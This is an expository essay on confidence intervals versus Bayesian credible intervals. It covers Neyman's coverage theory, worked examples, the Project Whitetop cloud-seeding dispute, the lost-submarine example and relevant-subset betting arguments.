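# Validity of probabilistic conclusions: repeated-sampling guarantees and subjective credibility in statistics

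## The two meanings of a 95 per cent interval

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data that vary by chance. For example, a survey reaches some households and misses others, and a laboratory instrument gives a slightly different reading each time. Statisticians therefore seldom report a single number on its own. They report an interval with a lower and an upper limit, and attach a percentage to it, most often 95.

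A 95 per cent interval can be a confidence interval or a credible interval, and the two look the same in print. Frequentist statisticians use "probability" for how often something happens over a long run of repetitions. The 95 per cent in their confidence intervals means that 95 per cent of the intervals their method yields contain the unknown quantity. Bayesian statisticians also use "probability" for degrees of belief. The 95 per cent in their credible intervals is how strongly the data and the statistician's prior assumptions warrant believing that the quantity lies between the two limits. In what sense can either percentage be true or false, and who other than the statistician could check it?

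The Bayesian reading is the older one. In the eighteenth century the English clergyman Thomas Bayes and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to reason from observed data back to the unknown quantity behind them, a method known as inverse probability. It required an assumption, made before seeing any data, about the unknown quantity, and the English statistician Ronald Fisher wanted to eliminate that assumption. Fisher (1922) likened the paradox of inverse probability to an "impenetrable jungle" and blamed its survival on the habit of using one name for both a true value and its estimate. With his "fiducial" argument of the early 1930s, he aimed to set limits on an unknown quantity from the data alone. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman took the idea further. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, credited Fisher with the discovery,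 complained that the word "fiducial" had caused misunderstanding, and proposed "confidence interval" instead. Neyman (1937) set out the full theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*.

### One measurement, two intervals

The unknown quantity, written θ (the Greek letter theta), is called the parameter. It is a fixed number, such as the true weight of an object, that the data should help to estimate. An instrument measures θ once and gives the reading x. Its errors follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures spread, and 95 per cent of normal errors are within 1.96 standard deviations of 0. A sampling model is a description like this one of how the data arise for each value that θ might have.

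Suppose the reading is x = 3.

The confidence interval depends only on the sampling model. Whatever θ is, the reading x falls within 1.96 of it with probability 95 per cent. When x is within 1.96 of θ, θ is also within 1.96 of x, so the rule "report everything from x − 1.96 to x + 1.96" yields an interval that contains θ with probability 95 per cent. For the reading of 3, the rule gives the interval from 1.04 to 4.96.

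The probability, for a given θ, that a rule's interval contains θ is the rule's coverage. If L(X) and U(X) are the lower and upper limits that the rule computes from data X, a 95 per cent confidence interval is one for which

P(L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X)) ≥ 0.95, for every value of θ.

Neyman's 1937 definition requires coverage of exactly 95 per cent, while the 1934 version requires at least 95 per cent. The 1934 version is more useful because counts, such as the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, are discrete, so there may be no rule with coverage of exactly 95 per cent.

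The credible interval also requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for θ before the data are seen. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone with this prior thinks θ is probably near 0 and assigns 95 per cent probability to the range from −1.96 to 1.96.

The reading then enters through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. (For a continuous reading like this one it is strictly a probability density, the height of the bell curve at x.) With x = 3 the likelihood is highest at θ = 3, and about 90 times higher there than at θ = 0. The word invites a mistake. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out, the likelihood of a parameter value is not the probability that the parameter has that value. To get from one to the other takes a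 prior and Bayes' rule, by which the posterior, the distribution of θ after the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Leaving out constants:

- prior: exp(−θ²/2)
- likelihood: exp(−(3 − θ)²/2)
- product: exp(−(θ − 1.5)²)

The product is again a bell curve, with mean 1.5, variance 0.5 and standard deviation √0.5, or about 0.71. The mean is halfway between the prior's 0 and the reading's 3 because the prior and the instrument have the same spread and so get equal weight. A 95 per cent credible interval is any interval that holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability. The usual choice leaves 2.5 per cent on either side, which here gives 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or 0.11 to 2.89.

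One reading has produced two 95 per cent intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 0.11 to 2.89. They overlap, but the second, the credible interval, does not include the reading itself. Both calculations are correct. The intervals differ only because the prior pulls the credible interval towards 0.

### What is random in each statement

A probability must refer to something uncertain, and for a confidence interval that is the interval itself. θ is fixed, but the reading changes from one measurement to the next, and the interval's limits change with it. The 95 per cent is the share of these intervals that contain θ over repeated measurements.

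For the credible interval, by contrast, the reading of 3 and the limits 0.11 and 2.89 are fixed, and θ is uncertain. The posterior distribution expresses how strongly a person who accepts the prior and the sampling model should believe in each possible value of θ, which need not itself vary.

The Bayesian statement that θ lies between 1.04 and 4.96 with probability 95 per cent does not carry over to the frequentist interval. Neyman asked in 1937 whether such a statement could be made about an interval from 1 to 2, and his answer was "obviously in the negative". Under his definition of probability, a statement about a constant can only have probability 0 or 1. The thousandth decimal of π, for example, is unknown to most people but is not random. One can ask for the probability that a decimal place drawn by lot holds a 7, but the thousandth digit either is a 7 or is not. Likewise, θ either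 lies between 1.04 and 4.96 or does not.

This is partly a matter of vocabulary. Neyman acknowledged in his 1937 paper that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had a theory in which constants do have probabilities, and he compared rival theories of probability with Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, each legitimate on its own postulates. But allowing θ to have a probability distribution does not by itself give the interval a 95 per cent probability of containing θ. In the running example, with the prior above, the posterior probability that θ lies between 1.04 and 4.96 is about 74 per cent. To get 95 per cent, one must start from a "flat" prior that favours no value of θ over any other, however large. Anyone who reads the confidence interval as a 95 per cent belief about θ has therefore adopted a particular prior, usually without noticing. Greenland and colleagues make the general point that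 an interval with a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value requires further assumptions, which are contained in the prior.

The misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret statistical results. In the best-known test on confidence intervals, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false by the frequentist definition, but only about 2 per cent of respondents marked them all as false. Experience made almost no difference. The figure is a little harsh, because one of the statements was that "we can be 95% confident" that the true mean lies in the interval, and Neyman's 1934 paper offers nearly the same wording as a rough description of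 what a confidence interval means. Some of the errors may therefore have been disagreements over wording rather than mistakes about probability.

Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, rejects the ban on probability statements about a finished interval, objecting that nobody reasons this way in medicine. Suppose a patient tests positive for influenza. The test detects 75 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of people without the disease, and 10 per cent of patients in the area have it. The probability that this patient has influenza is 81 per cent, and that number is useful to a doctor even though the patient either has the disease or does not. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but a weaker one to Neyman, because the 81 per cent depends on a prior, the 10 per cent. If only 1 per cent of patients had the disease, the same positive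 test would give 27 per cent. Public health records can supply the prior for influenza, but a confidence interval comes with no such figure.

Lee (2026), in the companion paper *Confidence as Forecast*, avoids the prior by treating "95 per cent" as a forecast that the interval contains θ and asking which forecast would score best in the long run. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the interval contains θ, 0 if not). This penalty averages 0.0475 for a constant forecast of 95 per cent and 0.05 for always asserting that the interval contains θ. The argument is correct and gives the everyday phrase a good sense, but it supports only a forecast by someone who knows how the interval was produced and uses nothing else. If quantities of this kind in fact cluster around 0 with standard deviation 1, about 74 per cent of the confidence intervals from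 readings close to 3 contain θ, and anyone who kept offering bets at 95 per cent on those cases would lose money. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on the logic of induction, draws the stricter conclusion that coverage is a purely frequentist property, with no bearing on the status of the statement that θ lies in this particular interval.

### What an outsider could check

A reader who did not do the analysis, such as a journal referee, a competitor or a government agency, might check the arithmetic, the assumptions, or how often statements of this kind turn out to be true. Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence of passing the others.

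Anyone with the reading, the standard deviation and the prior can recompute both intervals above in a few minutes. In larger problems the computation may be long and the software may contain errors, but there is still a definite answer that does not depend on anyone's philosophy. Given the prior and the sampling model, it is a mathematical fact that 95 per cent of the posterior probability lies between 0.11 and 2.89.

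Both intervals depend on the sampling model. If the instrument's errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of the assumed 1, the rule x ± 1.96 would have a coverage of about 67 per cent, and the credible interval would be wrong as well. An outsider can test this assumption by measuring an object of known weight many times. Greenland and colleagues stress that the model also includes assumptions about how a study is conducted, which nobody writes down as a formula. If the laboratory had taken five readings and reported only the largest, coverage would fall to 88 per cent, and the published "3 ± 1.96" would give no sign of it.

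The credible interval also depends on the prior, which needs its own justification. Neyman's 1934 paper quotes the economist and statistician Arthur Bowley, who had used the Bayesian method and warned that it rested on "assumptions that are difficult to verify". The difficulty depends on what the prior represents. If it describes a population, such as the errors in weight of all the parts a factory makes, old records can confirm or contradict it. If it expresses one person's opinion, records can show that the opinion was a poor guide, but not that the person didn't hold it, and another reader may start from a different opinion. The data also provide a weak check on the prior. Under the prior and model above, readings at least 3 away from 0 should occur about three times in a hundred, so x = 3 is some reason to doubt the prior but does not refute it.

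Neyman justified the confidence interval on the grounds that someone who always follows the rule will be right about 95 per cent of the time. This does not require repeating the same problem, since a thousand statements may concern a thousand different parameters. Someone who later learned the true values could count how many of the intervals contained them. If the intervals are independent and the coverage is exactly 95 per cent, the count should be about 950, give or take 14, and a count of 900 would discredit the claim of 95 per cent coverage. Credible intervals can be checked in the same way, although the expected count depends on which values of θ come up.

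A short record of hits and misses is much weaker evidence. Three or more of 20 sound intervals will miss by luck about one time in thirteen, and a single case cannot show whether the 95 per cent is right. If θ in the running example turned out to be 3.4, the statement "1.04 to 4.96" would be true and "0.11 to 2.89" false, but neither 95 per cent claim would be refuted, since each allows for one miss in twenty. In most research the true value never becomes known, so misses can be counted only in computer simulations, where the programmer chooses θ, or in the few fields where the true value is eventually learned.

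## What a proof of coverage guarantees, and on what conditions

We can seldom count how often confidence intervals miss the true value, so the case for them rests mainly on a mathematical proof that the rule producing them has 95 per cent coverage. The proof for the single reading relied on a symmetry between x and θ that most problems lack. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman gave a general construction that needs only a sampling model of known form.

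### Neyman's construction

The construction begins with the possible values of θ, before there are any data. If θ is 2, the reading falls between 0.04 and 3.96 with probability 95 per cent. Neyman called such a set of data a region of acceptance, and this one is labelled A(2) here. Every other possible value of θ gets a region in the same way. For example, A(1) runs from −0.96 to 2.96, and A(4) from 2.04 to 5.96. When the reading arrives, the statistician reports every θ whose region contains it. The reading of 3 lies in A(2) and A(4) but not in A(1). The values of θ whose regions contain 3 run from 1.04 to 4.96, the same interval as before.

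The proof is short. Write C(x) for the set of values that the statistician reports when the data are x. By construction,

θ is in C(x) exactly when x is in A(θ).

These are two descriptions of one event, so they have the same probability. With "| θ" meaning "if θ is the true value",

P(C(X) contains θ | θ) = P(X is in A(θ) | θ) = 0.95.

The proof relies only on θ having a region, and every possible value has one. Coverage is therefore 95 per cent whether the true value is 2 or 2,000, and the proof does not depend on any opinion about which is more likely.

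Neyman wanted the reported values to form a proper interval. This requires every possible set of data to lie in at least one region A(θ), and the values of θ whose regions contain the data to form an unbroken stretch. He showed that regions with the required probability can still fail the first requirement. Suppose two independent observations are drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, and A(θ) consists of the pairs in which both observations exceed 2.53 per cent of θ. The probability of such a pair is 95 per cent. But if the observations are 1 and 50, θ must be at least 50 to allow the larger one and below 39.5 to allow the smaller one. No value of θ satisfies both conditions, so the reported set is empty.

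Many choices of region pass both requirements, and they can give very different intervals. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) took ten observations of the same kind and built two 90 per cent intervals for θ. One runs from 1.54 to 2.86 times the average of the ten, and the other from the largest observation to 1.26 times it. If the average is 50 and the largest is 90, the first interval is 77 to 143 and the second is 90 to 113. Both rules have 90 per cent coverage, but the second interval is much more useful. Neyman also imagined two consultants to one government agency who analyse the same data by different valid rules and report "1 to 3" and "4 to 5". He advised the agency to learn enough about the long-run properties of both rules to choose between them. This is sound advice for choosing a rule in advance, but it is less help to an official who already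 has the two contradictory intervals, since both rules have the same coverage.

### The long run

Neyman compared the statistician with the bank in a game of chance. The bank has the same probability of winning whatever the gambler bets on, so it can forecast its results over a thousand games without knowing how anybody will bet. The gambler's choice corresponds to the unknown θ, and a win for the bank corresponds to a correct interval.

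A rule with 95 per cent coverage for every θ also has 95 per cent coverage on average over values of θ drawn from any prior, because the average of numbers that all equal 95 per cent is 95 per cent. Neyman recalled in 1977 that he had begun work on the theory as a "quasi-Bayesian", assuming that θ had an unknown prior distribution and looking for intervals whose chance of containing θ would not depend on it. Churchill Eisenhart, who attended his lectures in London, remarked that the theory would look nicer with no prior in it from the start, and Neyman took the suggestion.

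The law of large numbers, which applies to independent repetitions, connects coverage to a record of hits and misses even when, as Neyman allowed, every problem is different. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, gives a compact proof. For each problem, take the stated level and subtract 1 if the interval contains the parameter or 0 if it does not. At a level of 95 per cent the result is −0.05 for a hit and 0.95 for a miss, and its average is

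0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

The average is also 0 at any other level, as long as the coverage equals the level. By the law of large numbers, the mean of many such independent quantities tends to 0, so the share of correct intervals approaches the average stated level. This holds even if the parameters, the kinds of data and the levels change from one problem to the next. Independence matters because a thousand intervals from one faulty batch of measurements may all be wrong.

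Neyman's 1977 paper applies the same reasoning to hypothesis tests. A test either rejects a hypothesis, such as "this chemical does not cause cancer", or fails to reject it. Rejecting a true hypothesis is an error of the first kind, now usually called a Type I error, and the researcher fixes its probability in advance at some low level such as 5 per cent. Neyman asked readers to treat all the tests that scientists will ever perform, in fields as different as astronomy, highway traffic and radiation biology, as one long sequence, which he called "human experience". He wrote that the frequency of Type I errors over that sequence will be close to the average of the levels that the individual researchers chose. He was irritated by colleagues who thought that an error rate has meaning only when someone tests the same hypothesis repeatedly, and he suggested that doubters check his claim on a computer.

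The claim is correct, but the 5 per cent is a share of the tests in which the hypothesis is true, and it can be far from the share of rejections that are mistaken. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests at the 5 per cent level, 900 of the hypotheses are true, and the tests detect half of the 100 false ones. The researchers will make about 45 mistaken rejections and 50 correct ones, so nearly half of their rejections will be wrong. For this reason, Berger distinguishes a confidence level, which matches a frequency that people would meet in actual use, from a Type I error rate, which describes only imaginary repetitions in which the hypothesis is always true.

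### Why Neyman did without a prior

A statistician with a trustworthy prior could often report a shorter interval than one whose coverage is guaranteed for every θ. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* gives two reasons why such a prior is seldom available. Parameters are rarely random variables, and under Neyman's definition of probability a fixed number has no distribution. Even when a parameter does vary at random, its distribution is usually unknown, so the statistician lacks the prior that Bayes' rule requires.

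Forty years later Neyman illustrated the two situations. A government surveys a random sample of farms to estimate some average over all the farms in the country on 1 January 1976. There is one such average, and no chance mechanism produced it. A clinic, by contrast, measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients a year. The true levels vary from patient to patient, so they have a distribution, and knowing it would improve the estimate for each patient. But the clinic has only measurements with errors in them, and Neyman thought it a considerable problem to work back from their distribution to that of the true levels.

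The objection about randomness will not persuade anyone who uses probability for degrees of belief. The objection about ignorance is practical and weakens as records accumulate. The American statistician Herbert Robbins found ways to use a whole series of measurements to make up for the unknown prior, an approach known as empirical Bayes, which Neyman himself called a "brilliant idea". Empirical Bayes would help the clinic but not the farm survey.

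Neyman warned in 1937 that if a statistician knows nothing about θ and adopts a constant prior for convenience, the resulting probability need not match any frequency. Among many experiments that happened to give the same data, the proportion in which the true value lies in the interval may be far from the calculated probability. In the running example, the flat prior gives a probability of 95 per cent, but the frequency is 74 per cent in a population clustered around 0.

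### When coverage changes with θ

In the examples so far, coverage is the same for every θ, so it makes no difference whether one imagines repeating a single problem or moving through many. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, argue that moving through many problems is the case that matters. Their frequentist principle is that over repeated practical use, a procedure's average achieved accuracy should be no lower than the average accuracy its users report, and ideally equal to it. They stress the word "practical". Textbooks ask students to imagine drawing new data over and over for one fixed θ, but hardly anyone does this. People usually apply the same method to one problem after another, with a different θ each time.

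Their example is a count of successes in 50 trials, where θ is the probability of success in each trial. The 95 per cent interval for θ runs between the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points of a beta distribution, a bell-like curve whose shape depends on the number of successes. It was originally a credible interval, based on a prior that Jeffreys devised, but its coverage can also be computed. Bayarri and Berger use a version that starts at exactly 0 if there are no successes and ends at exactly 1 if there are 50. Without these adjustments, coverage would be zero when θ is 0 or 1.

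For most values of θ the coverage is fairly near 95 per cent, but at θ = 0.049 it drops to 88.4 per cent. This happens because 50 trials can give only 51 different counts, and so only 51 intervals. With no successes, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.0488. It contains θ = 0.0487 but just misses θ = 0.049, where a count of zero still occurs about 8 per cent of the time. Coverage therefore falls from about 96.6 to 88.4 per cent as θ crosses the upper limit.

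That is not a 95 per cent procedure by Neyman's definition, which requires at least 95 per cent coverage at every θ. A strict reader would call it an 88.4 per cent procedure. Reporting the lowest coverage over all θ is common practice, and Berger notes that it is safe in the long run, because actual accuracy can then only equal or exceed the reported accuracy. Neyman's construction can prevent the shortfall in coverage. At each θ, the statistician excludes counts from either end of the region only while their total probability at that end is at most 2.5 per cent. The resulting intervals always have at least 95 per cent coverage, but they are wider. The interval for no successes extends to about 0.071 instead of 0.0488, and at θ = 0.049 the coverage is almost 99 per cent.

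Bayarri and Berger instead average the coverage over values of θ near each point, with weights that spread about 0.05 to either side, and the result is always close to 95 per cent. The dips in coverage are so narrow that, for someone who works on a varied series of problems, about 95 per cent of the intervals will contain θ. To the objection that θ might be 0.049 every time, they reply that such a special value calls for a hypothesis test, and that different investigators would use different numbers of trials anyway. Averaging the coverage over 40 to 60 trials also smooths most of the dips, though less completely than averaging over θ.

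Their reply works for the scientific literature at large and less well for a single user with a fixed routine. Suppose a factory has a steady defect rate of 4.9 per cent and inspects 50 items from every batch. About 116 of every 1,000 intervals it computes will miss the true rate, compared with 50 at the stated level. Most of those misses will come from batches with no defects in the sample, for which the factory reports that the rate is below 4.9 per cent. Better coverage elsewhere never offsets these misses, because neither θ nor the number of trials changes. The average answer depends on an assumption about how θ varies from use to use, which amounts to a mild prior. Bayarri and Berger accept this, and describe their principle as a joint frequentist and Bayesian one. The worst-case answer needs no such assumption, but it gives everyone who uses it wider intervals.

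### The conditions

Every probability in the proof comes from the sampling model. Neyman's 1937 instructions begin by requiring that the statistician be certain of the model's form, and he repeats in a footnote that the long-run frequency depends on this condition. He wrote that the mathematics holds whether or not frequencies in nature settle down as the law of large numbers describes, but that every application assumes they do. If someone tosses an ordinary coin many times, the share of heads will very probably not approach one half. That requires a well-balanced coin and a proper method of tossing, and only experience can show that one has found them.

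Randomization plays the role of the method of tossing in surveys and experiments. Neyman warned that if a statistician picks a sample systematically, the conclusions about the population are usually false. In experiments, the danger is an experimenter who prefers one result. Neyman's 1977 example is a test of whether a food additive causes cancer in mice. An experimenter who likes the additive, or has money in it, may unconsciously give it to the strongest mice. Fisher's remedy was to choose the treated animals at random, which also supplies the probabilities used in the statistical analysis.

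Selective reporting breaks the guarantee even when the model and the randomization are sound. Suppose a study measures 20 independent outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, and computes a 95 per cent interval for each effect. The probability that at least one interval excludes zero is 64 per cent. If the researchers publish only an interval that excludes zero, the published interval is certain to be wrong, even though the method used to compute it has exactly 95 per cent coverage. Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Émile Borel asked researchers to choose the criterion for a test before examining the observations, and Neyman credited him with inspiring the theory of testing that he built with Egon Pearson. The coverage calculation also depends on the plan for when to stop collecting data.

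A reader who has only the published interval cannot tell whether any of these conditions held. Neyman learned this from Project Whitetop, an experiment in Missouri that ran for five summers in the early 1960s and tested whether seeding summer clouds with silver iodide from aircraft changes rainfall. Two statisticians prepared a sealed envelope for each day, containing a random instruction to seed or not to seed. Average rainfall was about 20 per cent lower on seeded days than on unseeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. The published descriptions stated that the experiment was "properly randomized in the statistical sense", and at first Neyman had no doubts about the finding.

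The doubts came from rain that fell before any aircraft took off. While testing a physical explanation for the loss of rain, Neyman and three colleagues examined the ten hours before the scheduled start of seeding (*Hypothetical Explanations of the Negative Apparent Effects of Cloud Seeding*, 1971). Seeding cannot affect rain that has already fallen, so under sound randomization seeded and unseeded days should have differed only by chance in those hours. But in three zones 90 to 180 miles from the centre, the seeded days were much drier. In one zone they averaged 0.021 inches of rain, against 0.099 on the other days. Neyman suspected, though he offered it only as a guess, that crews had heard storm forecasts and stayed on the ground on some days assigned to seeding. That would have moved rainy days out of the seeded group.

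Braham (1979), the scientist in charge, answered in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that the order of events ruled this out. A day entered the experiment only after the forecast was favourable, the chief pilot had reported that planes and weather were fit for flying, and the radar was working. The team opened the envelope after that. If a storm had frightened the pilots, the day would have been excluded before the draw, which does not harm the comparison. Braham maintained that this order held in every case, and added that an independent group had reduced the rain-gauge data without knowing which days were seeded. But he also reported that the team had included 21 days that failed one of its written criteria, because it judged that conditions were or would become favourable.

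Braham also replied on statistical grounds that the pre-seeding comparison covered only one class of days, which Neyman's group had picked out after the event because most of the rainfall difference lay there. Weather persists from morning to afternoon, so a class of days chosen for dry afternoons will tend to have dry mornings. The table, reproduced in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, contains 24 comparisons, covering eight zones and three measures of rain. In four of them the difference is large enough that chance alone would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time. Chance would normally produce about one such result in 24 comparisons, and because the measures overlap, four is less striking than it looks. Braham was in effect accusing the critics of the selective analysis that their own theory forbids. He also asked how anyone could allow for analyses that researchers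 "considered and rejected" and never put on paper.

His reply does more to weaken the evidence that the randomization was broken than to support the experiment's results. If the seeded days in that class were drier from the morning onwards, the afternoon difference does not measure the effect of seeding, whatever made the mornings dry. In the same 1979 exchange, Neyman repeated his group's warning that any conclusion from Whitetop, in either direction, called for "extreme caution".

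Neyman proposed that a government body that pays for a costly experiment, and already audits the spending, should also audit the randomization or, better still, monitor it while the experiment runs. A statement in the final report that the experiment was randomized is not enough. Whitetop had kept a record of the instructions in the envelopes, but the dispute was about what happened on the airfield each morning, and only an observer there could have settled it.

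By 1979 Neyman allowed that the randomization might have been faultless, and that the seeded days might have had drier mornings by chance, with the dry weather lasting into the afternoon. In that case the method kept its guaranteed error rate, and the Whitetop result was one of the errors. The rain gauges had recorded the imbalance before the first aircraft took off, but the error rate does not depend on that record because it is an average over every way the draw could have gone.

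## Cases where coverage is correct but the particular interval misleads

Coverage is an average over all possible data, but the observed data sometimes contain a clue to how reliable a particular interval is. The morning rainfall at Project Whitetop may have been such a clue, though its meaning was open to dispute. In the constructed examples below, the sampling model is known exactly, so the clue's effect can be calculated.

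### The lost submarine

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, imagine a 10-metre research submarine that has lost contact with its support ship. The ship has one chance to drop a line to the rescue hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull at an unknown position θ. Two air bubbles rise from independent random points on the hull, so each surfaces somewhere between θ − 5 and θ + 5.

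One rule is to report the interval between the two bubbles. The interval contains the hatch when the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch, which happens half the time, so it is a 50 per cent confidence interval wherever the submarine lies.

The distance between the bubbles, d, changes the picture. Since both bubbles come from the hull, their midpoint can be at most 5 − d/2 metres from the hatch, and every position within that range is equally likely. The midpoint therefore falls at random on a stretch of 10 − d metres centred on the hatch. The interval contains the hatch when the midpoint is within d/2 of it, which is a stretch of d metres. So for d up to 5,

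P(interval contains θ | d) = d/(10 − d).

When the bubbles are 1 metre apart, the probability that the interval contains the true value is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. At half a metre it is about 5 per cent. Beyond 5 metres it is 100 per cent, because two bubbles that far apart must come from opposite halves of the hull. This happens in a quarter of all cases. In the other three quarters, the interval contains the true value only a third of the time, so the overall rate is 50 per cent.

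The width of the interval is misleading too. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval is very short, but the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch. The interval is long when they are 9 metres apart, even though the hatch must then lie within a single metre.

Morey and colleagues compare this rule with others that also have 50 per cent coverage. One reports everything within 1.46 metres of the midpoint between the bubbles, and succeeds about 31 per cent of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart. Another reports the middle half of the positions that the bubbles leave possible, and succeeds 50 per cent of the time however far apart the bubbles are. This is also the 50 per cent credible interval from a flat prior.

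Neyman's theory ranks rules of equal coverage by how rarely they include false values. The best rule here is a modified version of the first, which gives the interval between the bubbles when they are less than 5 metres apart and all the possible hatch positions otherwise. The credible interval ranks below it. The best rule gives the interval "1 to 1.5" both for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 and for bubbles at −3.5 and 6. The interval has about a 5 per cent chance of containing the hatch in the first case and is certain to contain it in the second.

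### Objections to the example

The blog post *Statistics Wars and Submarines* rejects the example as unrepresentative, arguing that measurements rarely have sharp limits like the ends of a hull and that nobody would choose a 50 per cent interval when lives are at stake. It adds that all the proposed intervals have the same centre, so the rescuers should drop the line at the midpoint whichever statistician they believe.

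The point about the midpoint is correct, but it only settles where to drop the line, not what the 50 per cent means. Choosing a 50 per cent level makes the problem worse but does not cause it. A rule that reports everything within 3.88 metres of the midpoint has 95 per cent coverage, but it succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart. The post also argues that a long-run success rate is a sound basis for belief "without any other relevant information". That is reasonable, but the distance between the bubbles is relevant information.

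The objection about sharp limits is the strongest. If the readings have normal errors with a known spread, the distance between two of them carries no information about the error in their average, and the rule x ± 1.96 has no comparable weakness. Albers, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij (2018), in *Credible Confidence*, argue that confidence intervals and credible intervals with standard priors differ negligibly in practice in the two most common situations. Nalborczyk, Bürkner and Williams (2019), in *Pragmatism should Not be a Substitute for Statistical Literacy*, reply that this rule of thumb does not hold for more complex models.

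Morey and colleagues give a second example. Psychologists often want an interval for the share of the variation in their data that differences between groups explain. For three groups of ten people with very similar averages, a published method gives a 68 per cent interval from 0 to 0.01. The likelihood is still substantial at much larger values, so the narrow interval is not precise evidence that the groups hardly differ. If the averages are very slightly closer together, the 68 per cent interval is empty but the 70 per cent interval is not. Morey and colleagues found several published papers that reported intervals of this kind without comment. In the discussion below *Statistics Wars and Submarines*, its author answers that better intervals exist for this quantity. That is true, but the published method also has correct coverage, so a researcher could not rule it out on coverage alone.

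A similar exchange took place in the comments on *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*, a post in which the statistician Andrew Gelman endorsed the paper. One reader called the submarine argument "a bit dishonest" because no sane person would use such intervals. The reply on behalf of Morey and colleagues was that this was their point, and that the example goes back to a 1939 paper by the frequentist Welch.

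### Bets that an opponent could win

In 1956 Fisher used "recognizable subset" for a group of cases that an observer can pick out and whose success rate differs from that of the whole. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the idea into a betting game. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, applied it to particle physics.

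In Cousins's problem, the quantity θ, such as the mass of a neutrino, cannot be negative, but a reading x with normal error can be. In units of the error's standard deviation, the usual 95 per cent upper limit for θ is x + 1.64. Peter runs many experiments and announces this limit each time. Paula proposes that, if he means 95 per cent, he should offer her odds of 19 to 1 against each announcement and let her decide whether to bet after seeing x. She knows no more about θ than Peter does.

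If Paula bets only when x is below −1.64, she wins every time, because Peter's upper limit is then negative and θ cannot be. If she bets whenever x is below 0, she wins at least 10 per cent of her bets, whatever θ is, and she needs only 5 per cent to break even. She still profits in the long run if she bets whenever x is below 0.7.

A set C of possible data is a relevant subset if, for some fixed margin c above zero, either

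P(interval contains θ | data in C) ≤ stated level − c, for every θ,

or the probability is at least the stated level plus c for every θ. The phrase "for every θ" matters because Paula must be able to profit without knowing the true value. In the submarine problem, an opponent who bets at even money against the interval whenever the bubbles are less than 1 metre apart will bet in 19 per cent of cases and win about 95 per cent of those bets.

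Robinson (1975), in *Some Counterexamples to the Theory of Confidence Intervals*, added further cases. The problem also affects Student's t interval, the standard interval for the average of a normal population whose spread is unknown. Fisher had thought this interval had no recognizable subsets, but Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed in 1963 that he was wrong (Zabell 1992). They found a set of samples in which a 50 per cent t interval contains the average more than half the time, by at least a fixed margin whatever the average and spread. This error does less harm than one in the other direction, since the interval is right more often than claimed. Cousins reports that the later literature settled on requiring only that rules have no relevant subsets in which coverage falls short.

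Paula has no bet that wins whatever θ is if, for some prior whose total probability is 1, every interval that the rule produces holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability. The average success rate over that prior is then 95 per cent within any set of data she might choose, which would be impossible if the rate were below 95 per cent for every θ. David Wallace proved this in 1959. Ruling out such bets is a criterion that uses only frequentist probabilities, but it leads back towards Bayesian intervals.

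In *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) distinguish a betting loss in the long run from a certain loss on one case. In their example, each of two readings is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is a whole number. The interval from the smaller reading to the larger contains θ with probability 7/9. That probability is 1 if the readings differ and 1/3 if they are equal.

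Suppose someone sees two equal readings and still pays 7/9 for a bet that returns 1 if the interval contains θ. If this person also values the opposite bet at 2/9, the two prices are coherent, so no opponent can use them alone to guarantee a profit on this case. But if other people trade the same bet at 1/3, an opponent can buy it from them, sell it to this person at 7/9 and gain 4/9 whatever θ is. Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, a confidence level calculated from the full likelihood leaves no relevant subset. Their calculation multiplies the likelihood by an "implied prior" derived from the sampling model, so this remedy also resembles Bayes' rule.

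A frequentist can also reply by choosing a better rule. Cousins recommends one that he devised with Gary Feldman in 1998. It uses Neyman's construction, but for each θ it adds readings to the region in order of how well θ fits them relative to the physically possible value that fits them best. The interval is never empty, its coverage is exactly 95 per cent, and its lower limit is above 0 only when x exceeds 1.64. Cousins had found no subset that Paula could exploit, but he did not claim to have proved that none exists.

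Patching the old rule is less satisfactory. Around 2011, physicists searching for the Higgs boson used a version that treats every reading below −1 as −1, so the upper limit never falls below 0.64. The patched limit is always correct when θ is at most 0.64, so Paula can no longer be sure of winning, and the rule formally passes the test. But if θ is 0.65, the limit is wrong whenever the reading is below −1.

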